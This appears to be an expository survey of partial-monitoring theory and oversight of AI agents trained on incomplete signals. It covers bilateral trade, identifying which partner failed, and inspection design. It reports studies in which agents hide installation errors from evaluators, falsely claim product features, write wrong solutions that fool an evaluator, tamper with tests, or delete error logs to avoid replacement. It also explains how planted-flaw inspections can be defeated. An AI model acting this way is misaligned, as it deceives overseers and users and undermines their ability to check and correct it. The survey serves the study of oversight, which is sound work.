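How fast a platform can learn depends on its aim as well as its signal. A platform that maximizes its own profit earns the difference between its two prices whenever a trade occurs, so it can work out its profit from the single bit. *Optimal Regret for Profit Maximization in Bilateral Trade* (Castiglioni, Lunghi and Marchesi, 2026) achieves regret of order $T^{2/3}$ for such a platform, up to logarithmic factors and without assuming that valuations are independent. This is the best possible rate even for a seller who has to learn only about buyers. *Regret Bounds for Profit Maximization in Bilateral Trade* (2026) obtains the same rate when an adversary chooses the valuations. The profit-maximizing platform learns faster because it does not try to learn how much the traders benefit. An overseer who counts only accepted work as success makes its problem easier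 in the same way.

A platform that learns one side's valuation, as well as whether a trade occurred, can manage without separate prices. Jin (2026), in *Tight Regret Bounds for Bilateral Trade under Semi Feedback*, studies this setting, which arises, for example, when a government buyer's budget is public. The platform can achieve $T^{2/3}$ regret with a single price, even if valuations are correlated. It could tell the two markets above apart by posting 1/2 and looking only at sellers with valuations below 1/8, who never trade in the first market and always trade in the second. Jin also proves the $T^{2/3}$ rate for arbitrary sequences of valuations, provided the platform may subsidize trades from earlier profits.

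A more ambitious benchmark can make regret linear again. If a platform only has to break even on average, it can mix profitable price pairs with subsidized ones, and the best such mixture can gain twice as much as the best single price. An algorithm that learns the best single price therefore has linear regret against the best mixture. Lunghi and colleagues give an algorithm that uses only the single bit and has $T^{3/4}$ regret against the best mixture if the density is bounded. They also show that without a bounded density, regret is linear even with separate answers.

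Information about each pair can help much more. Cosson, Fusco and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Online Bilateral Trade*, assume that the platform sees $d$ features of each pair before posting its prices, and that each valuation is a weighted sum of those features, with fixed but unknown weights. They compare the platform with someone who knows both valuations in advance and can change prices in every round. Even so, regret doesn't have to grow with $T$. With separate answers, it is of order $d\log d$.

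If the platform sees only the single bit, it can't tell whether a trade failed because the buyer, the seller or both refused. Cosson and colleagues resolve this by offering one party a price that it is certain to accept, so that any refusal must come from the other. The platform may have to pay the seller more than it charges the buyer, but its total subsidy stays below a limit that doesn't depend on $T$. If the platform isn't allowed to subsidize any trade, their algorithm learns only from successful trades, since both parties must have accepted those. Regret still doesn't grow with $T$, but the guaranteed bound is of order $d\,6^d$, which before constant factors is 38,880 for five features and about 600 million for ten.

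These results depend on valuations that follow the features without noise. *Nonparametric Contextual Online Bilateral Trade* (2026) allows any relationship in which similar features lead to similar valuations, and also uses only the single bit. Cosson and colleagues note that regret in that model grows as a power of $T$.

The overseer's equivalent of the safe price is to make one party's contribution reliably good. If the partner is certain to have done its part, any failure must be the agent's. But the overseer then learns only how the agent performs with a reliable partner, and may need to know how it performs with its usual one.

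### Telling which partner deviated

Economists have asked a related question about people who work together and can see only a joint result: when does the result reveal who failed to do their part? Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (1994), in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information*, give a condition called pairwise full rank. Take a plan that says what everyone should do, and two of the players. For each action the first player could take while everyone else follows the plan, write a row with the probability of each public signal. Do the same for the second player and stack the rows. If the players have $m_1$ and $m_2$ actions, the condition requires

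$$\operatorname{rank} = m_1+m_2-1.$$

This is the highest possible rank, because the row for following the plan appears in both lists. When this condition holds, no deviation by the first player, including an occasional one, changes the signal frequencies in the same way as a deviation by the second. Under some further conditions, sufficiently patient players can then sustain almost any arrangement that gives each of them more than they could guarantee alone.

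A yes/no result can't meet the condition if both players have a choice to make. A table's rank can't exceed its number of columns, and this table has one column per signal. With two players and two actions each, the condition requires a rank of 3, but the two signals, success and failure, allow a rank of at most 2.

Suppose a project succeeds 90% of the time if both partners work, 60% if only the first shirks and 50% if only the second does. The success rate falls to 78% if the first partner shirks in 40% of rounds or if the second shirks in 30%, so it can't always show which one shirked. A third possible signal can be enough to tell them apart, even if it is unreliable. If failures came in two kinds, one more common when the first partner shirks and the other when the second does, the rows of signal probabilities for the three cases would normally be linearly independent.

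*An Example of a Repeated Partnership Game with Discounting and with Uniformly Inefficient Equilibria* (Radner, Myerson and Maskin, 1986) examines how this ambiguity affects efficiency. Two partners share the proceeds of a project and see only whether it succeeds. If they discount the future even slightly, every equilibrium of the repeated game falls short of full efficiency by at least a fixed amount that doesn't depend on how patient they are. If they don't discount the future, they can reach full efficiency.

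A simple example shows where the loss comes from. A success pays 10, which two partners split equally, and working costs a partner 2. The project succeeds 90% of the time if both work, 60% if one does and 30% if neither does. When both work, each expects $0.9\times5-2=2.5$ per round. A partner who shirks while the other works expects $0.6\times5=3$, a gain of 0.5. Shirking raises the chance of failure by 30 percentage points, so a failure must cost each partner at least $0.5/0.3\approx1.67$ in future earnings to keep both working. But the project fails 10% of the time even when both work, so even the smallest such penalty costs each partner about 0.17 per round, or 0.33 for the two together. This loss doesn't shrink when the partners are more patient.

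The partners can't avoid the loss by having one compensate the other. If the first partner paid the second after every failure, the first would have more reason to work, but the second would have less reason by the same amount. Both therefore have to lose after a failure, for example by ceasing to cooperate for a while. If the signal showed who had probably shirked, that partner could pay the other, and the partnership as a whole would lose nothing.

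Unlike the partners, an outside overseer can penalize both for a failure and keep the penalties, so the total value isn't lost, but it still won't know who was responsible. Whether it needs to know depends on what it has to decide. Pairwise full rank concerns identifying which of two players deviated, while global observability concerns comparing the losses of the overseer's own actions. That is why a yes/no result was enough in the choice example but useless in the blame example.

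### Many agents and hidden rewards

*On the Complexity of Multi-Agent Decision Making* (Foster, Foster and colleagues, 2023) connects learning with several agents to learning without seeing one's reward. In the multi-agent problem, a central learner controls all the agents for $T$ rounds and sees every agent's reward. It must then name an approximate equilibrium, a joint decision from which no agent would gain much by deviating. In the hidden-reward problem, a single learner sees a signal after each decision but never its reward, and must name a good decision at the end. As in partial monitoring, this learner knows which models of the world are possible and what each decision would earn under each of them.

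They prove that the two problems require essentially the same amount of data. One direction of the proof is short. The learner in the multi-agent problem tries to minimize the agents' incentives to deviate, which it never observes directly because they depend on what the agents would have earned from other actions. Treating those incentives as a hidden loss turns the problem into a hidden-reward problem of exactly the same difficulty.

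The other direction is more surprising because rewards are visible in the multi-agent problem. Foster and colleagues turn any hidden-reward problem into a two-player game in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The first player plays the original learner, and the second player's options ensure that good decisions in the original problem correspond to equilibria of the game. The rewards are visible in principle, but the game has so many options, controlled by a number $V$, that the learner is unlikely to find an informative one in $T$ rounds. The two problems then differ in difficulty by at most order $(T\log T/V)^{1/4}$, which is negligible when $V$ is much larger than $T$.

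The theorem rules out a general theory of multi-agent learning that avoids the difficulties of hidden rewards, but it doesn't imply that learning with several agents is usually hopeless. For ordinary two-player games with $A_1$ and $A_2$ actions, about $(A_1+A_2)/\varepsilon^2$ rounds are enough to reach a coarse correlated equilibrium, a relatively weak kind of equilibrium, to within $\varepsilon$. The paper also shows that knowing only how different the signals are between each pair of possible worlds isn't always enough to predict how long learning will take. It constructs two families of problems with the same rewards, in which any two possible worlds are equally easy to tell apart. One family needs about $1/\varepsilon$ rounds and the other about $1/\varepsilon^2$. At an accuracy of 0.01, that is roughly 100 rounds against 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

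An overseer's situation differs from this setting in three ways. The central learner controls every agent, while an overseer may control one agent but not its partner. The learner is also evaluated only on its final decision, not on the losses along the way, although the authors expect many of their results to extend to regret. And an equilibrium is a decision from which no agent wants to deviate, which may not be the best decision for the overseer. The theorem therefore can't show whether a particular oversight arrangement is hopeless, and the overseer still has to test its own loss and signal tables.

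## Training an agent on results that leave its conduct undetermined

An overseer can still train an agent by its results when the game fails the observability test. In reinforcement learning, the usual method, the agent attempts many tasks, a fixed rule turns what the overseer sees of each attempt into a number called the reward, and an algorithm makes high-reward behavior more frequent. In a hopeless game, training shows no sign of trouble, and the reward may even rise. But training can't correct conduct that doesn't affect what the overseer sees.

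### Equal signals earn equal reward

Suppose the reward depends only on the signal. Let $r(s)$ be the reward for signal $s$, and let $P_\pi(s)$ be how often that signal occurs when the agent follows policy $\pi$. The policy's expected reward is

$$R(\pi)=\sum_s r(s)\,P_\pi(s).$$

The policy affects this sum only through the signal frequencies, so two policies with the same frequencies earn the same expected reward. This is true for every $r$, so the overseer gains nothing by rewarding acceptance more generously or penalizing failure more harshly. It is also true for jobs with many steps, if $s$ stands for everything the overseer sees from beginning to end.

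In the shortcut example, the client accepts every translation, whether the agent works properly or leaves flaws for the partner to catch. Let $x$ be the share of jobs in which the agent takes the shortcut, and let each acceptance earn 1 point. The expected reward is $(1-x)+x=1$ for every $x$, so training has no systematic effect on $x$, which stays near its starting value or drifts at random.

This changes if the developer deducts $c$ points for the extra time that proper work takes. The reward then includes a penalty for proper work but no credit for its benefit. Its expected value becomes $1-c(1-x)$, which rises with $x$, so training moves the agent towards always taking the shortcut, however small $c$ is and however many flaws the partner misses.

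A tiny deduction can still change an agent's behavior quickly. Group relative policy optimization, a common algorithm for training language models, compares several attempts at the same task. In its standard form, it divides each reward's difference from the group's average by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If two of four attempts earn 1 point and the other two earn 0.99, the rescaled rewards are +1 and −1, the same as if the original rewards were 1 and 0.

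An agent that always takes the shortcut has a regret of 0.7 per round if the partner would miss every flaw. The overseer could have guaranteed a regret of at most 0.21 per round by picking the shortcut in a random 30% of rounds. Successful training can therefore be worse than no training in a hopeless game, because it turns an accidental preference into a fixed policy.

Nearly equal signals cause a similar problem, but the overseer can fix it. In the earlier case, the partner misses half the flaws and clients complain about 1% of those. Suppose a complaint cancels the point for acceptance. The shortcut's expected reward is then only 0.005 lower than that of proper work, so deducting more than 0.005 for the time proper work takes gives the shortcut the higher expected reward, although its true loss is 0.2 higher. If the overseer instead deducts 100 points per complaint and 0.3 for the time,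 differences in expected reward match differences in loss. The factor of 100 is one of the weights from the observability test. The overseer can't apply such a weight in the original example because it has no complaints.

### Rewards that may be wrong anywhere

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) reaches the same limit for agents that act over many steps. The agent moves between states of an environment, each with a true reward between 0 and 1, but it receives only an observed reward, which an unknown corruption function may have changed. In one example, a house robot gets the highest reading by standing in the shower, which short-circuits its reward sensor. Regret is the true reward the agent misses compared with a policy chosen with knowledge of the environment.

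Their no-free-lunch theorem covers the case where the true rewards and the corruption can be any functions. Every policy's worst-case regret is then at least half that of the worst possible policy. The proof pairs each world with a reversed one, in which every true reward $r$ becomes $1-r$ and the corruption cancels the change:

1. The agent observes the same rewards in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both.
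2. If it collects a total true reward of $G$ over $t$ steps in the first world, it collects $t-G$ in the second.
3. Let $M$ and $m$ be the most and the least that any policy can collect in the first world. The most that any policy can collect in the second is then $t-m$.
4. The agent's regret is $M-G$ in the first world and $(t-m)-(t-G)=G-m$ in the second. These add up to $M-m$, so one of them is at least half of that.

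$M-m$ is the regret of the worst policy in the first world, so choosing the first world to make $M-m$ as large as possible gives the theorem. The theorem's bound is the two-world bound $ab/(a+b)$ with $a=b$. A robot that avoids the shower and bakes cakes is no safer, because the cake reward might be the corrupt one.

Limiting the corruption may not be enough to prevent high regret. Everitt and colleagues consider environments with $n$ states whose rewards may be unreliable. The agent can move freely, most states offer a fair reward, and at most two are corrupt. They study one agent that maximizes observed reward and another that uses observed reward only as evidence about true reward. In the worst case, each agent's average regret per step approaches $1-1/n$, which is 0.99 with a hundred states. After exploring, the second agent settles on the state it considers best, but the same observations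 could come from another world in which that state has the lowest true reward and the state that looked worst has the highest.

An agent can do much better by randomizing over several states instead of committing to one. In the same environments, at least 20 of the hundred states have an observed reward of 0.8 or more, and at most two of those are corrupt. An agent that chooses among them at random gets an average true reward of at least 0.72, so its regret is at most 0.28 per step. Everitt and colleagues call this kind of randomization quantilization. It helps only if good states greatly outnumber corrupt ones.

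Their other remedy is decoupled feedback, in which the agent can learn about a state's reward from another state. Suppose there are two states, at most one of them corrupt, and the agent observes a reward of 0 in the first and 1 in the second. Without decoupling, the true rewards could be 0 and 1, both 0, or both 1. If the agent can observe both rewards from each state and gets 0 and 1 both times, the true rewards must be 0 and 1, because any other pair would require both states to be corrupt.

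In general, suppose at most $q$ states are corrupt. The agent can learn every true reward in a finite expected time if it can get information about each state's reward either from a state known to be safe or from more than $2q$ states, most of which must be uncorrupted. Its average regret then shrinks to zero. The proof assumes that corruption depends on where the agent is when it gets the information, not on what the information is about. Similarly, an overseer could rely on the majority of three reviewers if at most one of them is unreliable. A majority of three clients who can't read the original text would not help, because all three would accept the same flawed translation.

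In the observability test, the signals are the observed rewards, and the loss difference is the difference in true reward between two policies. The reversed world is a shift that leaves every signal unchanged, and decoupled feedback adds rows to the stack of signal matrices. But we can't settle these problems in general by calculating a rank, because a condition such as "at most one state is corrupt" is not linear. The learner is also the agent, so it has to reach a state before it can get information there.

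### Evaluators who see part of the work

Many developers obtain rewards from people's judgments. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, evaluators compare pairs of attempts, an algorithm fits a reward to their choices, and the developer trains the agent on that reward. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study the case where an evaluator sees only part of each attempt and fills in the rest from their beliefs. They conclude that, with unlimited comparisons and a fixed relation between events and observations, training favors whatever looks best to the evaluator on average. Two attempts that look the same get the same reward, as in the derivation above.

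Let $J$ be a policy's true average value and $J_{\text{obs}}$ the average value it appears to have. If $E^+$ is the average amount by which evaluators overestimate attempts and $E^-$ the average amount by which they underestimate them, then

$$J_{\text{obs}}=J+E^+-E^-.$$

If the trained policy looks better than the truly best one but is worse, its $E^+-E^-$ must be higher. Lang and colleagues prove that the evaluators must therefore overestimate it more than the best policy, underestimate it less, or both. They call the first deceptive inflation and the second overjustification, and define both without referring to intention.

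Each has an example in which an agent installs software and the evaluator reads the log. In the first, the agent can suppress error messages while installing CUDA, a package for programming graphics chips. An evaluator who sees nothing about CUDA in the log can't tell whether the agent skipped the installation or hid a failure. If the evaluator thinks hiding is unlikely enough, the agent learns to hide errors.

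In the second example, the agent can install the Python package NumPy quietly, install it with a long log that the evaluator dislikes, or skip it. To the evaluator, a quiet success looks the same as skipping. In a simulation where the evaluator was 90% sure that silence meant success, the trained agent skipped the installation. When the evaluator was only 10% sure, the agent installed the package with the long log, a behavior called overjustification. In neither case did the agent learn the best policy, which was to install the package quietly.

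Lang and colleagues then assume that the training system knows exactly what the evaluator believes after each observation. Even so, unlimited feedback may leave some of the evaluator's values undetermined. In the CUDA example, a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent would have suppressed errors, so the feedback determines only an average of the evaluator's values for the two cases. A reward that strongly favors success with suppressed errors fits all the evaluator's choices. In the NumPy example, the feedback determines the values up to a constant, which doesn't affect the choice of policy.

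Lang and colleagues tested this correction in four simulated cases where ordinary training had produced a wrong policy. Training with the correction produced the best policy in three of them, but in the fourth the agent still hid errors. Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three successes to luck, because the feedback in that case was also ambiguous.

The algebra closely resembles that of the observability test. The evaluator's judgments are the signals, and the difference in true value between two courses of events corresponds to the loss difference. In a partial-monitoring game, however, the overseer knows how bad each outcome would be but not which one occurred. Here the training system has a full record of events but not of how much the evaluator values them. Modeling the overseer's beliefs wouldn't help in the shortcut example, because the overseer already knows that a missed flaw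 is bad, and nobody has a record of whether the partner would have missed one.

### When modeling beliefs is enough

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) replaces beliefs about whole courses of events with beliefs about a few features. The evaluator's score for an item is a weighted sum of the features the evaluator believes it has, and the item's true value uses the same weights on its actual features. The training system has both sets of features but not the weights. It can calculate every item's true value if each item's list of actual features is a linear combination of the lists the evaluator believed in. If nothing is known in advance about the weights, this condition is also necessary.

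One of their examples concerns code with four features: vulnerability, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. The evaluator scores four pieces of code and believes none is vulnerable, although one is.

| Code | Vulnerability | Syntax errors | Simplicity | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| D, as the evaluator sees it | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
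| D, as it really is | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The first four rows all have a zero for vulnerability, so no weighted sum of them gives the last row. A reward that favors vulnerable code therefore fits the evaluator's scores as well as one that penalizes it. Suppose the evaluator also scores a fifth piece, with features (1, 0, 0, 1), and notices the vulnerability. Subtracting the score for D from the fifth score gives the weight of a vulnerability. If the fifth score is −3 and the score for D is 2, the weight is −5. The system can then correct the score for D to −3 without the evaluator ever discovering the mistake, provided the system knows that the evaluator made it.

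Knowing every mistake is demanding, but Lang and Forré show that an approximate description of the evaluator's beliefs can be enough if it is flexible enough to represent the true one and still leaves no ambiguity. They suggest, but did not test, building such descriptions from the internal representations of large AI models. Outside knowledge can also help, as it can in the observability test. For example, if children who like scary stories are known to dislike moral lessons to the same degree, one unknown weight determines the other.

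An agent can also ask about preferences it can't infer. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) proves that if a fixed share of tasks is ambiguous and the agent never asks before acting, its expected number of errors grows linearly with the number of tasks. If the agent asks up to $k$ well-chosen questions with $m$ possible answers before each ambiguous task, the chance of an error on that task falls to at most $m^{-k}$. If 200 of a thousand tasks are ambiguous, asking three yes/no questions before each of them reduces the expected number of errors to at most 25. This bound still grows linearly if $k$ is fixed, though more slowly. Asking also requires a user who knows the answers.

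### Agents that influence what the overseer sees

Lang and colleagues leave out agents that directly control the observations, such as a system that manages someone's savings and also reports on the savings' performance. The partial-monitoring model already covers such an agent if the overseer selects its policy, because each policy has its own signal matrix, and a policy that hides errors has a less informative one. An agent that decides for itself is harder to handle because its conduct is then part of the hidden outcome.

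Suppose an overseer decides each month whether to keep or replace an agent, and sees its error log either way. Keeping a good agent has a loss of 0, keeping a bad one has a loss of 1, and replacing either has a loss of 1/2. If a bad agent always leaves errors in the log, the overseer can learn which choice is better. But if a bad agent can delete its errors, its log can be identical to a good agent's. The game is then hopeless, because the overseer should keep the good agent and replace the bad one but can't tell them apart from the log.

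Hiding information doesn't always mean that an agent has bad aims. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, study an assistant that shares the human's goals, although only the human knows exactly what they are. They define interference as an action that gives the human less information than another action with the same effects on the world and the same immediate reward. They find three reasons for a helpful assistant to interfere:

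- The assistant may know something the human doesn't. In one example the human sees a list of software versions but not which ones will work, and the assistant can only remove items from the list. The best it can do is remove the versions that won't work.
- The assistant may want to learn what the human prefers. By misreporting which two computers are available, it can turn a trivial choice into an informative one.
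- The human may make more mistakes when given more detail. Suppose the better of two command options is worth 1 or 7 points with equal probability and the worse one is worth nothing. In their model of human error, a summary that identifies only the better option leads to an average of 3.93 points, and a full manual that also gives its value leads to 3.86.

Emmons and colleagues also prove when interference is unnecessary. If the assistant has no private information, or can send the human unlimited messages without penalty, at least one best pair of strategies for the human and the assistant involves no interference. Interference can also be defined more broadly, by judging the assistant's policy as a whole, and at least one best pair always avoids interference in this sense. In the software example, a human who knows the assistant's policy learns more from the shortened list than from the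 full one, because the missing versions are the ones that don't work.

These theorems assume that both sides follow the best joint strategy, or in the third case that the human makes mistakes of a known kind, so they don't apply to an agent whose training has rewarded it for looking good. An overseer can't infer from missing records alone that the agent has bad aims, but it has still lost the signals it needs to check the agent.

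### What experiments have measured

The theorems describe what ideal training would favor under their assumptions. Experiments with language models show that training can increase reward while the quality of the work falls. The cause is not always that two policies earn the same reward.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained shopping assistants to discuss three products with a user. The assistant could see a table of each product's price and eight features, which was hidden from the user. A larger language model played the user and supplied the ratings. One version of the assistant learned from ratings given right after the conversation, and the other from ratings given after the simulated user had learned some of the consequences of its decision. With immediate ratings, satisfaction rose during training while the users' true utility fell. In one case the assistant claimed that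 two televisions had the required 8K resolution when neither did.

The researchers then tested both versions on 200 people. True utility was −1 if the chosen product lacked the required feature and 0 if the person bought nothing. For a suitable product, it was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid.

| Average result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings with hindsight |
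|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the facts, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

Users of the first version would have been better off on average buying nothing. An overseer who saw only the immediate ratings would have seen almost equal scores for the two versions, with the worse version slightly ahead. For the first version, Liang and colleagues found no significant correlation between immediate ratings and true utility.

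Automatic checks can have the same weakness. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes an experiment in which a language model transforms an input according to a table of rules, and the check looks only at the last part of the answer. Every correct answer passes, but so do wrong answers whose last part is correct, and both earn the same reward. True correctness affects training only through separate audits, so the researchers can measure gains in reward separately from gains in correctness.

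*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) suggests a similar explanation for language models that reach answers to science questions by guessing and checking. If training rewards a model only for matching the final answer, the model does better by guessing than by giving up, and it gets the same reward for a lucky search as for a derivation. The paper offers this as a conjecture and doesn't test it by training a model.

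In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model was rewarded when an evaluator answered questions about its solutions favorably. Accuracy improved at first, but after long training it fell sharply while the reward kept rising, because the model had learned to write wrong solutions that the evaluator approved. Giving the evaluator the true answers for only 1% of the tasks prevented the collapse. This result fits the theory's distinction between scarce and absent information, but it comes from one training method, and 1% may not be enough elsewhere.

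Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, trained models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on small grid games that have an observed reward and a hidden score that measures what the designers want. In one game, the agent should complete laps of a track but also earns points each time it crosses an arrow in the right direction. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter models learned to step back and forth over one arrow, which earned an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden score near zero. A much larger model, untrained on the game, completed laps and averaged about 24 in observed reward and about 48 on the hidden score. The observed reward therefore hardly distinguished the two policies, and the trained models never tried completing laps. Prompts that encouraged exploration and a longer record of past moves did not fix similar failures in another game.

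That other game is closer to the shortcut example. A short route saves steps but crosses a tile that the agent should avoid, and the observed reward penalizes this only when a supervisor is present. The largest model reached an observed reward of about 40 and a hidden score of about 25 before its training had fully converged.

The agent can sometimes change the check itself. In *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, 2026), a model can pass a test by solving an arithmetic puzzle or by altering the testing program, and the experiment separately records whether the solution is correct. Models learned to tamper with the test when as little as 1% of the examples used for earlier training contained tampering, and the behavior returned during reinforcement learning. Tampering earns the same reward as a correct solution and more than an honest failure, so a habit learned from a few bad examples can survive training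 meant to reward only correct work.

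## Adding a signal: separate trials, inspections and records

An overseer can sometimes repair a hopeless game by adding a signal. The overseer can use the failed observability test to choose one, because a new signal helps only if its frequency changes under a shift that the existing signals don't reveal.

### Choosing a signal

1. Write out two worlds that the shift connects and that have different best actions.
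2. For each signal the overseer could add, work out how often it would occur in each world. If $S_{\text{new}}$ is its signal matrix and $v$ is the shift, the signal can help only if $S_{\text{new}}\,v\neq 0$.
3. Add the new rows to the stack and repeat the test for every pair of candidates, because a signal can reveal one shift and miss another.
4. If the game now passes, work out its class and the size of the weights, which determine how long learning will take.

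The overseer who is deciding whether to hire a second reviewer can't tell how often the agent's errors coincide with the partner's lapses. With the outcomes in the order "neither fails, only the partner fails, only the agent fails, both fail", the hidden shift is (1, −1, −1, 1). Asking another expert to check the agent's drafts adds the row (0, 0, 1, 1). Its product with the shift is zero, so this expert can't help, however many drafts they check. An alarm that only reports whether anything went wrong adds the row (0, 1, 1, 1), whose product with the shift is −1. Because this isn't zero, the alarm's frequency depends on the overlap. If each party fails in 20% of jobs, the alarm goes off in 40% of jobs when the failures never coincide and in 20% when they always do. The overseer can therefore calculate the overlap without learning who failed on a particular job.

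More data of the same kind can't do this, and more detailed data may not help either. In the shortcut example, the overseer could ask clients to rate each translation from one to five stars instead of asking only whether they accept it. But clients who can't read the original text would rate a flawed translation as highly as a correct one, so each rating would be equally common whether or not the partner misses flaws.

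### Changing one party at a time

In the blame example, 40% of translation jobs fail, and the overseer can't tell whether the agent is at fault in 30% of jobs and the partner in 10%, or the other way round. As with the safe price in bilateral trade, the overseer can make one side's contribution certain by giving a random sample of jobs to a partner who always does their part. The agent is then responsible for every failure in the sample, so the expected failure rate is 30% in one case and 10% in the other. If the overseer runs 100 such trials and blames the agent when at least 19 fail, it will be wrong less than 1% of the time in either case.

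One kind of trial may not be enough when faults overlap. Some jobs fail only because the agent leaves a flaw and the partner misses it, so correcting either error would save the job. In other failures, each party makes an error that would ruin the job by itself, so both errors must be corrected. The next table includes both cases.

| | Only correcting the agent would help | Only correcting the partner would help | Either would help | Neither would help | Job is fine |
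|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual team | fail | fail | fail | fail | fine |
| Reliable partner | fail | fine | fine | fail | fine |
| Reliable agent | fine | fail | fine | fail | fine |
| **Loss difference, correct agent minus correct partner** | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The game passes the test when the overseer runs both kinds of trial, one with a reliable agent and one with a reliable partner, because the loss difference is the failure rate in the first minus the failure rate in the second. If those rates are 12% and 25%, correcting the agent is better by 0.13 points per job. The overseer doesn't need to know how many failures fall into the two overlapping groups. Trials with only a reliable partner aren't enough, because the failures of that team and of the usual team don't determine the loss difference.

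These trials assume that the agent works the same way whoever its partner is. They also require a reliable substitute, since the substitute's errors would count against the agent. They would not help in the shortcut example, where the client accepts every translation regardless of who edited it.

When every party is software, the overseer can run a trial on a job that has already failed by restoring the system to an earlier point, changing one contribution and letting the job continue. *DoVer* (2025) tests explanations of failures this way, by editing a message from the agent that coordinates the team and checking whether the rest of the job goes better. The method needs detailed logs and a way to restart from a saved point. *DoVer* also changes only the coordinator's messages, so it can't repair a failure that occurred because the other agents lacked a necessary ability.

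*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) argues against blaming a failure on something in an agent's history without this kind of evidence, because a person or model who only reads the record can't distinguish a cause of the failure from something that happened alongside it. The paper cites a software-maintenance benchmark in which agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when each job started from a correct code base, but 36.5% when they inherited the code left by earlier jobs. The comparison changes only what the agent inherits, so it measures how much of the later failure comes from earlier work.

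Restarting a job faithfully can be hard because a saved state may leave out something that affects the run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools failed at random, and restored each state five times. The copies agreed with each other in all 24 cases, but they differed from the original run in 9 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 cases when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states had left out the position of the random number generator, and restoring it as well removed every difference. An overseer who only compared the copies with each other, or only looked at final results, would have missed the problem, because the final results were also the same in every case. The experiment used a scripted policy instead of a language model, so it doesn't show how often such errors would mislead an overseer about a real agent.

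### Planting a flaw

The shortcut example needs a signal that depends on whether the partner catches flaws. The overseer can get one by telling the agent to work properly, then inserting a known flaw into the draft and seeing whether the partner repairs it. Suppose this adds 0.2 points to the 0.3 for proper work, and that the 0.2 includes the time to remove the flaw if the partner misses it.

| | Partner would catch a flaw | Partner would miss a flaw |
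|---|---|---|
| Proper work | loss 0.3, accepted | loss 0.3, accepted |
| Shortcut | loss 0, accepted | loss 1, accepted |
| Plant a flaw | loss 0.5, caught | loss 0.5, missed |

The loss difference between proper work and the shortcut, (0.3, −0.7), now equals 0.3 times the "caught" row minus 0.7 times the "missed" row, so the game passes the test. It is hard rather than easy because planting a flaw always loses more than proper work and the other two actions reveal nothing. This is a form of decoupled feedback, since the overseer learns about the shortcut without taking it.

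| Regret | 1,000 rounds | 1,000,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| No inspections, lower bound of $0.21\,T$ | 210 | 210,000 |
| Inspections, $T^{2/3}$ with constants ignored | 100 | 10,000 |
| Inspections, estimate for a simple plan | about 20 | about 2,000 |

The middle row gives only the rate of growth, and the actual regret could be several times higher or lower. The last row estimates the worst-case regret of a plan the overseer could follow if the partner misses flaws at a constant rate. The overseer plants flaws in the first 34 of 1,000 rounds, or the first 3,400 of a million. It then permanently chooses the shortcut if the partner missed fewer than 30% of them, and proper work otherwise. Most of the remaining regret comes from partners who miss close to 30% of flaws. With these partners, the overseer often picks the wrong policy but loses little by it. If the partner's habits might change,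 the overseer should spread the inspections randomly over the whole period.

The repair fails if the partner might handle planted flaws differently from the agent's own, for example because it recognizes them or because they are easier to spot. The table then needs a third outcome, in which the partner would catch a planted flaw but miss a real one. The shortcut loses 1 point under this outcome, but planting a flaw still produces the signal "caught". Moving rounds from "would catch either" to the new outcome reverses the best policy without changing how often each signal appears, so the game is hopeless again. The overseer should therefore take planted flaws from the agent's real mistakes where it can, and avoid announcing them.

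The overseer loses less by learning from inspections that are also useful work. Suppose it can let the agent take the shortcut and then check the finished translation. Checking loses 0.1 points, and repairing a flaw that the partner missed loses another 0.3. This policy is the best of the three when the partner misses between about 14% and 67% of flaws. The other two are therefore never tied for best, and the overseer can compare either of them with checking by using only the signals from checking. This makes the game easy, and regret grows like $\sqrt T$.

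### Deciding which jobs to inspect

An overseer may be able to predict from a job's features, such as the length of the text, whether the partner will catch a flaw. It can then inspect only where it is unsure. *Efficient contextual partial monitoring with general function approximation* gives a general method for games with such features. In each round, a statistical model trained on past signals uses the visible features to predict how likely each outcome is. The method calculates every action's expected loss from these predictions and picks an action at random, with probabilities that depend on the class of the game.

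In a hard game, it takes the action that looks best with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and otherwise picks any of the $k$ actions with equal probability. In an easy game, it tries an action less often the worse it looks. If $\hat\ell_a$ is the predicted loss of action $a$ and $\hat\ell_b$ the lowest predicted loss, the probability of each action other than the best-looking one is

$$p_a=\frac{1}{k+\kappa(\hat\ell_a-\hat\ell_b)},$$

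where a higher $\kappa$ means less exploration. The method was already familiar from bandit problems, and it turns out to work unchanged in easy partial-monitoring games.

With a finite list of $N$ candidate prediction models, one of which must be correct, the guarantees are of order

$$\left(T^2k^2\beta^2\log N\right)^{1/3}\ \text{for hard games and}\quad \sqrt{T\,m^2k^2\log N}\ \text{for easy games}.$$

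Here $\beta$ is the largest weight needed to turn signals into loss differences, and $m$ is the number of different signals. In the game with planted flaws, $k$ is 3 and $\beta$ can be 0.7. With 1,000 candidate models, the hard-game formula gives about 31,000 points over a million rounds, before constant factors. That is more than the 10,000 in the table above, but the benchmark is stricter because it uses the best action for each job's features instead of one action for all jobs.

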